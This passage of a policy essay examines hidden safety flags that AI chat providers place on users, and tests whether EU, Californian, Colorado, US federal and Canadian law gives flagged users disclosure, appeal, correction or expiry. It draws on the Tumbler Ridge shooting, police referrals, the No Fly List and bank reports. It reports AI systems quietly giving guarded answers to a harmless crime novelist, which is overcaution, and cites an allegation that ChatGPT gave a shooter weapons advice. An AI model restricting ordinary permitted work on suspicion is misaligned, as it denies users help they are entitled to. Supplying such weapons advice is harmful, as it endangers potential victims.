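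This is a good reason not to expect gratitude for an appeal form, but weak grounds for abolishing one, because the experiment measured perceptions and not whether appeals corrected mistakes. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes another laboratory experiment that did measure accuracy, a game in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated the conditions of content moderation in 2018 and 2019. When players could appeal to an outside body, the player acting as the platform made more accurate initial decisions.

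That result depended on the outside ruling being binding and on the person who appealed paying a fee that was "not negligible" and was refunded only if they won. The European Commission's first draft of the Act adopted the fee model, but the final version made rulings non-binding and fees optional and nominal. The experiment therefore supports outside review of flags in principle, but it doesn't show that the EU's version improves first decisions.

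### Strikes at YouTube and Meta

A *strike* is a persistent flag that the user can see. YouTube and Meta both count violations this way and publish the penalty for each strike and when it expires.

Under YouTube's rules as of 2025, a first violation usually leads to a warning, which expires after 90 days if the user takes a short training course and doesn't break the same policy again in that time. Further violations bring strikes. The first strike blocks the user from uploading for one week, and a second within 90 days blocks them for two weeks. A third within the same 90 days closes the channel. Each strike expires 90 days after YouTube issues it, and deleting the offending video doesn't remove the strike sooner.

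Meta's penalty scale, which the company revised in 2023, has more steps. On Facebook, one strike brings only a warning, and the next few can restrict the user from a particular feature, such as posting in groups, for a limited time. The seventh strike blocks all posting for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week and the tenth for 30 days. Strikes expire after a year.

If the novelist had a strike instead of a safety note, she would know that it existed, what it restricted, what penalty another strike would bring and when it would expire. Even OpenAI's formal warnings have no published end date.

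When a platform publishes its penalty scale, users can plan around it. A user with two strikes on YouTube can follow the rules until one expires and then break them again. A company can accept that risk more easily for insults than for weapons. Strikes are easier to dispute than notes about intent, because each strike is tied to a specific post that both sides can review.

They don't help much when a company skips the steps. Both companies can close an account immediately for severe violations. According to Ströbele Romero's *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026), Meta has suspended organizations and individuals, often queer or progressive ones, without clear reasons, which has led critics to accuse it of censorship. In December, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a review of how Meta disables accounts. The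 Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, will examine an Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture.

Regulators have secured a more modest improvement. On 30 November 2026 the EU made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to comply (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). People who appeal the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). A form like that would let the novelist send her publishing contract. But Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the commitments don't solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

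### Delay, volume and deference to the machine

Outside appeals are slow compared with how long many flags last. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days in the year to March 2026, though it has since cut that by about two weeks. At 65 days, a user who appealed a YouTube strike on its first day would have had less than a month of the strike left when the ruling came. OpenAI's seven-day cybersecurity limit would have ended long before the ruling. Outside review is therefore best suited to bans and flags that last for many months, while short restrictions need a quick internal check or no check at all.

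Platforms complain mainly about the volume of appeals. Eleven certified bodies now hear disputes at no charge to the user, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards quantity over quality. Any body that charges users a fee loses them to those that don't, so Appeals Centre Europe never collected the five-euro fee it had announced, and Hungary's body dropped its fee of about ten euros in March 2026. The three authors draw on their experience with a working group of online platforms, which have an interest in fewer appeals, but their account of the competition between bodies is convincing.

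A refundable fee would deter some frivolous appeals against AI flags. It would also deter honest users who can't judge their chances because they can't see the evidence. AI providers may need such a fee less than social media companies, because part of the growth in social media disputes comes from organizations that file hundreds of reports about other people's posts. A flagged user would normally appeal only her own flag.

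Article 23 also lets platforms control volume by suspending people who file manifestly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. YouTube decided about 7 million complaints in the same period, so it imposed roughly one suspension for every five complaints. Either a very large share of its users file unfounded complaints or its threshold for suspension is low. Someone who appeals several times because no reply gives a reason could easily look like an abuser, and would then have a second flag that blocks appeals against the first.

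Human review can also become a formality. Article 20 requires staff to supervise decisions but does not require them to read each complaint. Reviewing each of the 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's data for five minutes would occupy about 4,200 full-time reviewers for half a year, so companies have a strong reason to allow much less time.

Reviewers who have seen the machine's answer also tend to adopt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers got about 80% of the scans right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers got 82% and 46% right. The radiologists had the full image and years of training. A moderator who sees "Possible intent to harm another person" above three questions about poison has less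 to judge from. That moderator would do better to read the conversation and the novelist's explanation before seeing the label.

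## Do new AI and platform laws cover these flags?

The Digital Services Act could give the crime novelist an explanation and an appeal, but only if her assistant is a type of service that must provide them. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a *very large online search engine* under the Act. The duties attached to that designation mostly help regulators, auditors and researchers, and give individual users very little.

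### What the designation requires

A search engine counts as very large once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to 30 September 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

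Under the EU rules, OpenAI must assess and reduce the *systemic risks* of its service, pay for an independent audit every year, give vetted researchers access to internal data and report on its content moderation twice a year, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May adds that OpenAI must also assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue.

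These rules don't entitle the novelist to see her note, but they could reveal the error rates that providers don't publish. Article 34 requires companies to consider their moderation systems when they assess risks, including harm to fundamental rights. An auditor could therefore ask how many flagged users turned out to be harmless, and a researcher could request appeal results for each type of flag.

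It is unclear how far this reaches into ordinary chats. Euronews reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that a request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the designation, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

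However, the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from its search service and from "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may be one of these systems. If so, the assessment should cover safety notes, since they change how the chat function answers.

### Who is owed reasons and an appeal?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users different rights depending on what a service does. A *hosting service* stores information that users provide, at their request, and its users are entitled to a statement of reasons. An *online platform* is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public, and only its users get access to the Act's internal complaint systems and outside dispute bodies. The definition of a search engine doesn't mention storage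 or publication, so a company that ran only a search engine might not owe its users either right.

ChatGPT does more than search, and the designation doesn't determine its status for every purpose. According to the Act's recitals, services are classified case by case based on their technical functions, and a company whose services fall into several categories must meet the duties for each.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts. Users can reopen and continue old conversations, so they implicitly ask for the storage. Hacker and colleagues, whom they cite, object that the model, not the user, produces the text. That is a good reason not to treat the answers as hosted content, but it doesn't apply to the prompts, and the novelist's flag came from her prompts. The argument for hosting therefore looks strong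 for saved chats, though it is weaker for temporary chats, which the user has chosen not to keep.

Article 17 requires even a hosting service to give reasons only for restrictions it imposes because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms. The novelist's questions about poison are probably neither illegal nor a breach of the terms. If OpenAI simply made its answers more cautious, it could say that it was being careful, not enforcing a rule. An adult in teen mode has the same difficulty getting reasons, because nobody has accused him of breaking the law or the terms.

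The restriction must also be of a listed type, such as suspending an account or suspending the service "in whole or in part". *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) classifies reduced speed as a restriction of the service. That would help a penetration tester if an account-level check delayed every request she made. Rerouting her to a weaker model might also count as suspending part of the service. A slightly more guarded answer is much harder to fit into any of the listed types.

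Another exception applies to the chemistry student with the blocked safety identifier. A company has to give reasons only if it has the user's electronic contact details, and OpenAI has only a code for this student.

The right to appeal is even less likely to apply, because a private chat isn't available to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse think that even a conversation shared by link doesn't count as public, since other users can't find it in a directory. They do count public *custom GPTs*, versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish for others. The creator of a crime-writing GPT could therefore have a right to appeal its removal, but the novelist has no right to appeal a note from her private chats.

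Users' rights may also depend on whether the assistant is part of a social network. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source says the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of one, as xAI's Grok is. Two people who ask the same questions about poison could have different rights if only one of them asks inside a social media app.

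Stan argues that the platform label would have shielded OpenAI from liability, since platform law protects companies that host other people's content. The Act's text makes this less of an obstacle to granting appeals. It protects a host only for information that users provide, which wouldn't naturally include a model's own answers, and its procedural duties are independent of liability. Lawmakers could therefore give ChatGPT's users an appeal without shielding OpenAI from liability for what the model writes.

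### Duties that apply to every intermediary

Some of the Act's rules bind OpenAI whether ChatGPT is a search engine, a host or both. Article 14 requires a company to explain in its terms what restrictions it imposes on users' information, including its use of algorithms and human review, and to apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. Article 15 requires it to publish yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation.

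OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* say that the company may limit features or suspend accounts, and refer users to its *Transparency & content moderation* page for details. That page lists account restrictions, warnings, blocked search results and limits on sharing, but not notes that make later answers more cautious. If such a note counts as a restriction, the page's general description looks incomplete, and a user could complain about the omission without proving that ChatGPT is a host.

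Article 12 also requires a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI has designated an AI chat interface as its contact point for EU users, though it also gives a phone number. Whether this meets the requirement depends on how easily a caller can reach a person.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic treat as covered

OpenAI's report for 2025 under the Act covers ChatGPT itself, ChatGPT search, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. In it, OpenAI writes that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, which deals with platform appeals, but doesn't specify which ones. Including ChatGPT in the report does not mean OpenAI accepts that platform rights apply to every private chat.

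The report for 2024 describes something close to a persistent user-level flag. An automated system tracked each account's violations and sent warnings, and OpenAI could disable a service or close the account for repeated misuse. People usually reviewed the individual violations that could lead to closure, and users could generally appeal a closure to a human. These practices match much of what the Act requires of platforms. But they concern breaches of OpenAI's rules, so they don't help a user flagged only on suspicion.

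In its report for May to December 2025, Anthropic says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act, but doesn't say which. It mentions blocked web links and action against accounts, and complains that the official reporting template doesn't always suit a service like Claude. A banned Claude user can't tell from the report whether Anthropic believes it owes her a statement of reasons or offers one by choice.

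Even a user who had platform rights might struggle to find an outside body to hear a dispute. The Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán says in *How can I dispute a platform decision?* that it certified Appeals Centre Europe to judge how social media platforms apply their terms. A dispute about a chatbot would seem to need a different body or a wider certification.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for, and its heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III. Those purposes include hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services such as public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance. Access to a chatbot isn't on the list, so the high-risk duties mostly don't cover limits on an assistant account.

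A similar judgment could be high-risk if an employer made it. Annex III covers monitoring at work, so it would probably apply to a system that scored employees' chats to evaluate their behavior.

The Act treats *emotion recognition* as high-risk and defines it as inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data. The novelist's provider inferred her intention from typed words, which aren't biometric. A voice assistant's note about hostile intent might qualify if it drew on the sound of her voice.

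Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation to people affected by decisions based on most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives no right to correct the record or appeal, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the explanation.

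An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since Article 86 depends on the high-risk list, it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

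Two of the Act's bans come closer to covering user-level flags, and both have applied since February 2025. The ban on social scoring covers private companies that rate people over time by their behavior or predicted characteristics, if the score leads to unfavorable treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context. Permanently blocking a user over a few ambiguous messages could raise the question of proportionality. A temporary check on requests similar to those that triggered it looks proportionate and stays in the same context.

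The other ban covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime *solely* from profiling or personality traits. "Possible intent to harm another person" reads like such a prediction, but the provider would answer that it relied on what she asked and wasn't doing police work. The ban is a much better fit for a system that suspected her because of her age and neighborhood.

### California and Colorado

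California comes closest among American states to a general right over flags, though its best-known new rules don't cover them. The state's regulations on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027, require notice before use, a way to opt out or appeal to a human, and an explanation on request. They apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in a *significant decision* about financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. Losing a chatbot account isn't on that list, even for a security researcher who needs the tool for her work, because the provider hasn't denied her a job.

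The state's older right to correct personal data, in force since 2023, has no such list. It covers Californians' dealings with most large companies, and the statute's definition of personal information includes inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone. Attorney General Rob Bonta's Opinion No. 20-303 (2022) concluded that people can ask to see inferences a company generated internally, though the company can protect trade secrets such as its algorithm. A Californian novelist could therefore ask for the note and then ask the provider to correct it, normally within 45 days.

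She might not win, because the company may consider all the circumstances, including whether the information is objective or subjective, and a suspicion is highly subjective. If the company refuses to correct information about her health, she can add a written statement, which would help with a note about self-harm. State officials enforce the right to correction, and she can't sue for damages if the company refuses.

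Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further by giving people reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct the data behind it and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then moved to replace it with a narrower one starting in 2027. The change matters little for chatbot accounts, because the original law also covered only decisions about things such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care.

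### The Federal Trade Commission

No federal statute gives Americans a general right to contest an AI company's flags. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

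An inquiry into safety incidents may push providers to flag more people, but the same legal power could also protect flagged users. A company could be acting deceptively if it promised human review of appeals but let software reject them. It could be acting unfairly if it hid a restriction from paying customers who couldn't reasonably avoid the harm. The agency has already considered account restrictions. In 2025 it asked the public about technology companies that restrict users over their speech, including through opaque bans and appeals. The novelist can complain to the agency, but officials decide whether to bring a case.

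### Laws that require detection

Other laws require providers to look for signs of risk in users, or at least to act on the signs they find. California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to assistants that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take breaks and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law on AI companions expressly requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts.

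These laws don't require a lasting flag for self-harm. A provider can notice a worrying message, offer a helpline and store nothing about the user. Age is different, because a provider that learns a user is 14 has to treat them as 14 in the next conversation too.

From July 2027, California's law requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued, without identifying anyone, but not how many were mistaken. A provider risks a lawsuit under this law if it misses a suicidal user but risks nothing under it if it wrongly flags a hundred novelists, so a cautious company will accept many false positives.

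Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so the duty to report starts when the provider becomes aware of such information. A provider that scans every conversation will find far more of it, and some will be wrong.

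If ChatGPT is a hosting service, the novelist has a stronger claim to be given reasons for some restrictions, but OpenAI also has to consider whether "possible intent to harm another person" is a suspicion it must report. If it reports her, Article 18 doesn't require it to tell her. Correcting OpenAI's record afterwards would not correct the copy held by the police.

Canada has been debating a similar duty since the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. As of late May, the country had no clear legal framework requiring AI companies to report threats, according to Giansante in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. The response up to then was mostly talks and promises. The minister for AI met OpenAI's chief executive, and they reportedly discussed letting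 Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct contact point. Local chambers of commerce wanted to ban under-16s from AI tools.

Giansante argues for enforceable reporting duties and compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report serious threats. The comparison supports having the law, rather than each company, set the threshold for reporting. But Canada's money-laundering law also makes it an offense to reveal a report in order to prejudice an investigation, and a similar rule for chatbots could discourage providers from notifying flagged users. The proposal for expert review is more promising for people like the novelist, since someone outside the company would read the conversation before the police did.

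### The laws against the four rights

The last column applies each law to the novelist's safety note, assuming she lives where the law applies. The table includes the GDPR for comparison.

| Law | Disclosure | Contestability | Correction | Expiry | The novelist's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, all intermediaries | General description of restrictions in the terms | Contact point that isn't solely automated | None | None | Possibly, if the note counts as a restriction |
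| Digital Services Act, hosting services | Reasons for listed restrictions | Information on available appeals | None | Duration of the restriction, where relevant | Doubtful, because she probably broke no rule |
| Digital Services Act, online platforms | Same reasons as for hosting | Internal complaint and outside body | Reversal of a wrong decision | None | Probably not, because her chats are private |
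| Digital Services Act, very large search engines, from January 2027 | Audits, public reports and researcher access | None for individuals | None | None | Indirectly, if the risk assessment covers chats |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of certain high-risk decisions | None | None | None | No |
| GDPR | Copy of the data on request | Human review of significant automated decisions | Correction or completion | Erasure when no longer needed | Yes, but human review depends on the effect |
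| California's rules on automated decisions, from January 2027 | Notice and explanation | Opt-out or human appeal | None of their own | None | No |
| California's privacy statute | Copy on request, including inferences | Request to the company | Yes, for inaccurate data | No longer than reasonably necessary | Probably |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 text | Notice and reasons | Human appeal, where feasible | Yes | None | No |
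| California's companion chatbot law | Publication of the self-harm protocol | Lawsuit over a violation, not over a wrong flag | None | None | No |
| Federal Trade Commission's powers | Action against deception | Complaint, with no right to a decision | Possible through an order | Possible through an order | Only if the agency takes up the case |
| Canadian rules on reporting threats, as of May 2026 | None | None | None | None | No |

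## When should safety limit notice and appeal?

The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge is the best-known reason to put safety ahead of a flagged user's rights.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). An automated system at OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in Brumfiel's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

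Reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that they closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. Giansante writes that some employees had wanted to alert the police. Later lawsuits allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's advice to do so, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this, according to a copy of NPR's summary on Stealth Edit Watch.

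OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back missed her. The company discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Little is known for certain about what she wrote there. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, summarizes a *Mother Jones* report of violent conversations in the months before the attack. *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine's September account did not disclose its sources.

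OpenAI has since described a looser test for referrals. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but a referral no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if the company found it today. That is hard to evaluate because the company made the judgment knowing what happened next. A fairer test would mix the account with several hundred old flagged ones and ask reviewers who didn't recognize it which they would report. If they chose it along with half of the others, the new criteria would catch the shooter but also lead to police visits to many harmless people.

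The case is weaker evidence for keeping flags longer than it first appears, because the flag hadn't lapsed. OpenAI had closed the account, so keeping a safety note on it for longer would have changed nothing. The failures, if they were failures, were the decision not to refer the case and the missing link to the second account. The missing link is a reason to keep enough information to recognize people who were banned for violence after human review, but it doesn't justify keeping a note that no person has checked, like the crime novelist's.

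The case also supports reopening old decisions when the criteria change. O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, which she sent 16 days after the shooting, so at least some of it seems to have come before the attack. She doesn't mention anyone reviewing accounts closed under the old test. Even if someone had, we don't know what the police would have done with a report.

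### The case for silence

The basic argument for secrecy is that warning a dangerous user can do far more harm than hiding a false flag from a harmless one. A novelist who isn't told about a false flag gets worse answers, but if the provider warns someone who is planning a murder, another person may die.

Suppose *q* is the chance that a flagged user is dangerous, *e* the extra chance of serious harm if a dangerous user is warned, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit of notice to a harmless user. Silence is better when

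*q* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*.

In the earlier example of a detector for rare dangers, about 8% of flagged users were dangerous, so withholding notice is better only if *e* × *H* is more than about 11 times *B*. If a death is a million times as bad as a few months of guarded answers, withholding notice is better once warning a dangerous user raises the risk of a killing by about 1 in 90,000, even though eleven out of twelve users who aren't told are harmless.

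A case from Florida shows why someone might accept that trade. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *USA Today*, describes a man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers checked on the woman and learned that he had been harassing her by phone and text. They arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges and received eight years' probation. If OpenAI had told him when it reported him, he might have known the police were coming before she knew she was in danger.

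The problem with the formula is that a large enough *H* can justify almost any secret. The result depends heavily on *e*, which nobody has measured and which varies with what the provider discloses. *e* could even be negative, because a warning may deter someone. OpenAI itself says a ban makes clear to users that "they have crossed a line". *B* is far too low if a false flag can lead to police coming to the user's home.

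### What a warned user might do

A warned user may become more careful or move to another service, leaving the provider unable to monitor them. This is a serious objection to telling people that they are under investigation, but it is less convincing for ordinary restrictions, which users can often see anyway. A ban can't be kept secret from the person banned, and Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after hers, according to Giansante. With a hidden note, someone watching for signs of suspicion will probably notice the guarded answers sooner than a novelist who doesn't know she is a suspect, so secrecy may work worst on the people it is meant for. Secrecy also protects people only if someone is watching the account and can act.

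A provider has good reason to withhold notice while the police are looking for a weapon, a phone or a letter, because the user could destroy it and the provider can't preserve it. This reason is weaker for chats, since the provider can save a copy before it sends the notice.

Detailed reasons can also reveal how detection works. Even if one explanation may be harmless, people can compare many and work out what the system responds to. That is a reason to withhold thresholds and signals the user doesn't know about, but little reason to withhold the novelist's own questions from her, since she wrote them.

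The best reason not to tell a user about a flag is the risk of violence against a particular person. That reason applies to the Florida case, in which the messages identified the victim and the police found evidence of harassment outside the chats. It doesn't apply to the novelist's note, which names nobody.

### When the police come

Suppose the novelist's provider reports her to the police. Officers arrive expecting someone who may be planning a murder, and find her looking after her father, who has heart trouble. She might clear things up in ten minutes by showing them her manuscript, but they might also search or arrest her, and her father might learn from them that she had been asking how to fake a heart attack.

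OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, but didn't say how many led to charges or how many concerned threats to specific people (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, one of them about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. We can't count this as a false positive, but it shows how severely a referral can affect someone before a court rules on their guilt.

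The lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The records in the Florida case had the same gap. A missing reply could matter a great deal to the novelist. If the assistant had answered one of her questions by suggesting a twist for chapter nine, an officer who saw only her messages couldn't know that it had.

OpenAI now volunteers user data in emergencies far more often than governments request it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. There were ten in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. The report for that earlier period refers to a policy on notifying users about government requests. But OpenAI's April statement on referrals doesn't mention telling users that it has reported them on its own initiative, even after the danger has passed.

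Providers are mostly under pressure to report more. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police, according to Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026), and some of the new detection laws penalize providers for missing signs of risk. There is no comparable lawsuit on behalf of harmless users who get a police visit, and a user who never learns where the tip came from can't complain about it.

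### People who stop confiding

Psychotherapists have argued about this problem since a killing in Berkeley in 1969. A student, Prosenjit Poddar, told his therapist he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Poddar quit therapy and later killed her. Nobody had warned her or her family. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Justice Clark, dissenting, predicted that this duty would discourage violent patients from seeking treatment or speaking openly, and so lead to more violence.

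Both sides can claim the facts. The therapist broke confidence and lost his patient, but a warning to Tarasoff might have saved her.

Someone who has frightening thoughts about hurting a relative may tell an AI assistant because he can't tell anyone else. If he believes the police might read his messages, he may say nothing, and the assistant then can't encourage him to get help. OpenAI's published test for police referrals covers harm to other people, but a person in crisis is unlikely to look it up first. Keeping individual flags secret doesn't remove this fear, because users still see news reports of arrests. Secrecy may even increase the fear, since users can only guess what the company reports. A plain public description of the test, with examples of what the company doesn't report, would probably reassure more people than it would help to avoid being reported.

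### The No Fly List

The US government keeps a list of people whom airlines may not carry on flights to, from or within the country. For years, a traveler who was turned away at the airport could file an inquiry, but the reply letter neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list.

In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen people who had been refused boarding challenged this system. Judge Anna Brown, of the federal court in Oregon, applied the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. She found that being unable to fly was a serious loss. She also found a high risk of error, because the government needed only a reasonable suspicion and travelers couldn't correct a file whose contents they had to guess. She accepted that national security was a compelling interest, but found that it didn't require silence in every case. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the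 list and to give them reasons they could respond to. Where the reasons were classified, she suggested an unclassified summary or disclosure to a lawyer with a security clearance.

A few months later, after years in court, the government told seven of the thirteen that they weren't on the list. A policy of never confirming or denying flags hurts even people who don't have one, because they can't rule it out. If an AI provider refuses to discuss safety notes, any user who gets an oddly cautious reply is left with the same doubt.

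After the ruling, the government adopted a procedure that lets American citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding find out whether they are on the list. Those who are can ask which criterion they met and receive an unclassified summary of the grounds, as far as security allows. They can reply in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration then makes the final decision, which a court can review.

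Four of the original plaintiffs remained on the list and argued that this still wasn't enough. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled against them. It accepted reasonable suspicion as the standard and held that the government could withhold some of its reasons and evidence and did not have to give them a live hearing. Together, the two rulings mean that the Constitution requires the government to disclose some information but not its full file, at least for flying. Critics can fairly object that a summary written by the accuser may leave out whatever helps the accused, which is why it matters that a judge can read the secret material.

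*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned a flag that the government had already removed. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen on the No Fly List, alleged that FBI agents had offered to take him off it if he became an informant. He sued, and in 2016 the government removed him without explaining why. It then asked the courts to dismiss the case, and an official declared that Fikre wouldn't be put back on the list "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court held unanimously that the case wasn't moot, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't list him again for doing the same things. The Court didn't decide whether the listing had been lawful or what evidence he was entitled to see.

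The novelist would have a similar worry if her provider quietly deleted her note after a complaint. Without an explanation, she couldn't know whether her next question about poison would bring it back.

### Bank reports

Banks are under stricter secrecy rules. An American bank must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. Federal law forbids the bank and its staff to tell the customer about the report or to disclose anything that would reveal it exists. The law also protects the bank from being sued over the report. The ban on disclosure has no end date, so a customer whose transfers turned out to be innocent may never learn of the report.

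There are good reasons for this secrecy. A money launderer who heard about the report could move the funds within minutes, and staff who file reports need protection from angry customers. The report itself doesn't freeze an account or block a payment, which limits what the customer loses. It only gives the government information, and the government needs other legal powers before it can act against the customer. Bank examiners from outside the bank can also inspect the reports.

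The ban covers the report but not the transactions behind it. If the bank decides to close the account, it can tell the customer so. In practice, banks often explain very little, partly because staff worry that any detail will hint at a report. As a result, a rule meant to hide one document also hides the reasons for a decision the customer can see.

A safety note differs from a bank report because the provider acts on it directly. The banking rule therefore gives some support for keeping a police referral secret, but not for hiding a restriction on the user's account. If Canada or another country requires AI companies to report threats, the law should explicitly distinguish the two. Otherwise a cautious provider may tell flagged users nothing.

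### Disclosure in four steps

Both systems suggest that a provider should have options between full disclosure and none. It can tell a user that a restriction exists without giving the category, give the category without the grounds, or summarize the grounds without handing over the evidence. Each further disclosure helps the user more but may also help a dangerous person more, so the provider needs a separate reason for withholding each one.

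| Step | What the novelist would read | What could justify withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction exists | "Some of your answers are more cautious because of earlier conversations." | A specific risk that knowing would lead to violence, or a police investigation that it would spoil |
| Its category | "The restriction concerns possible harm to others." | The category would expose someone who had reported the user, such as a partner |
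| A summary of the grounds | "In March you asked several questions about poisons that resemble natural death." | The summary would reveal a signal the user doesn't know about, or facts about another person |
| The evidence itself | The messages, the note and any scores | Thresholds, methods and other people's data, which an independent reviewer could see instead |

The third step matters most for an appeal, because the novelist doesn't know what to explain until then. She doesn't need the scores. The EU treats trade secrets similarly, in that a regulator or court can examine material that a company won't show the customer.

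A provider shouldn't be allowed to stop at the first step just because it has a general fear of evasion. That fear applies to every user, so accepting it would bring back the blanket silence that Judge Brown rejected. The provider should have to point to something about the particular user. It could have pointed to a named victim and a deadline in the Florida man's case. It has nothing similar on the novelist, so she should get the first three steps at once.

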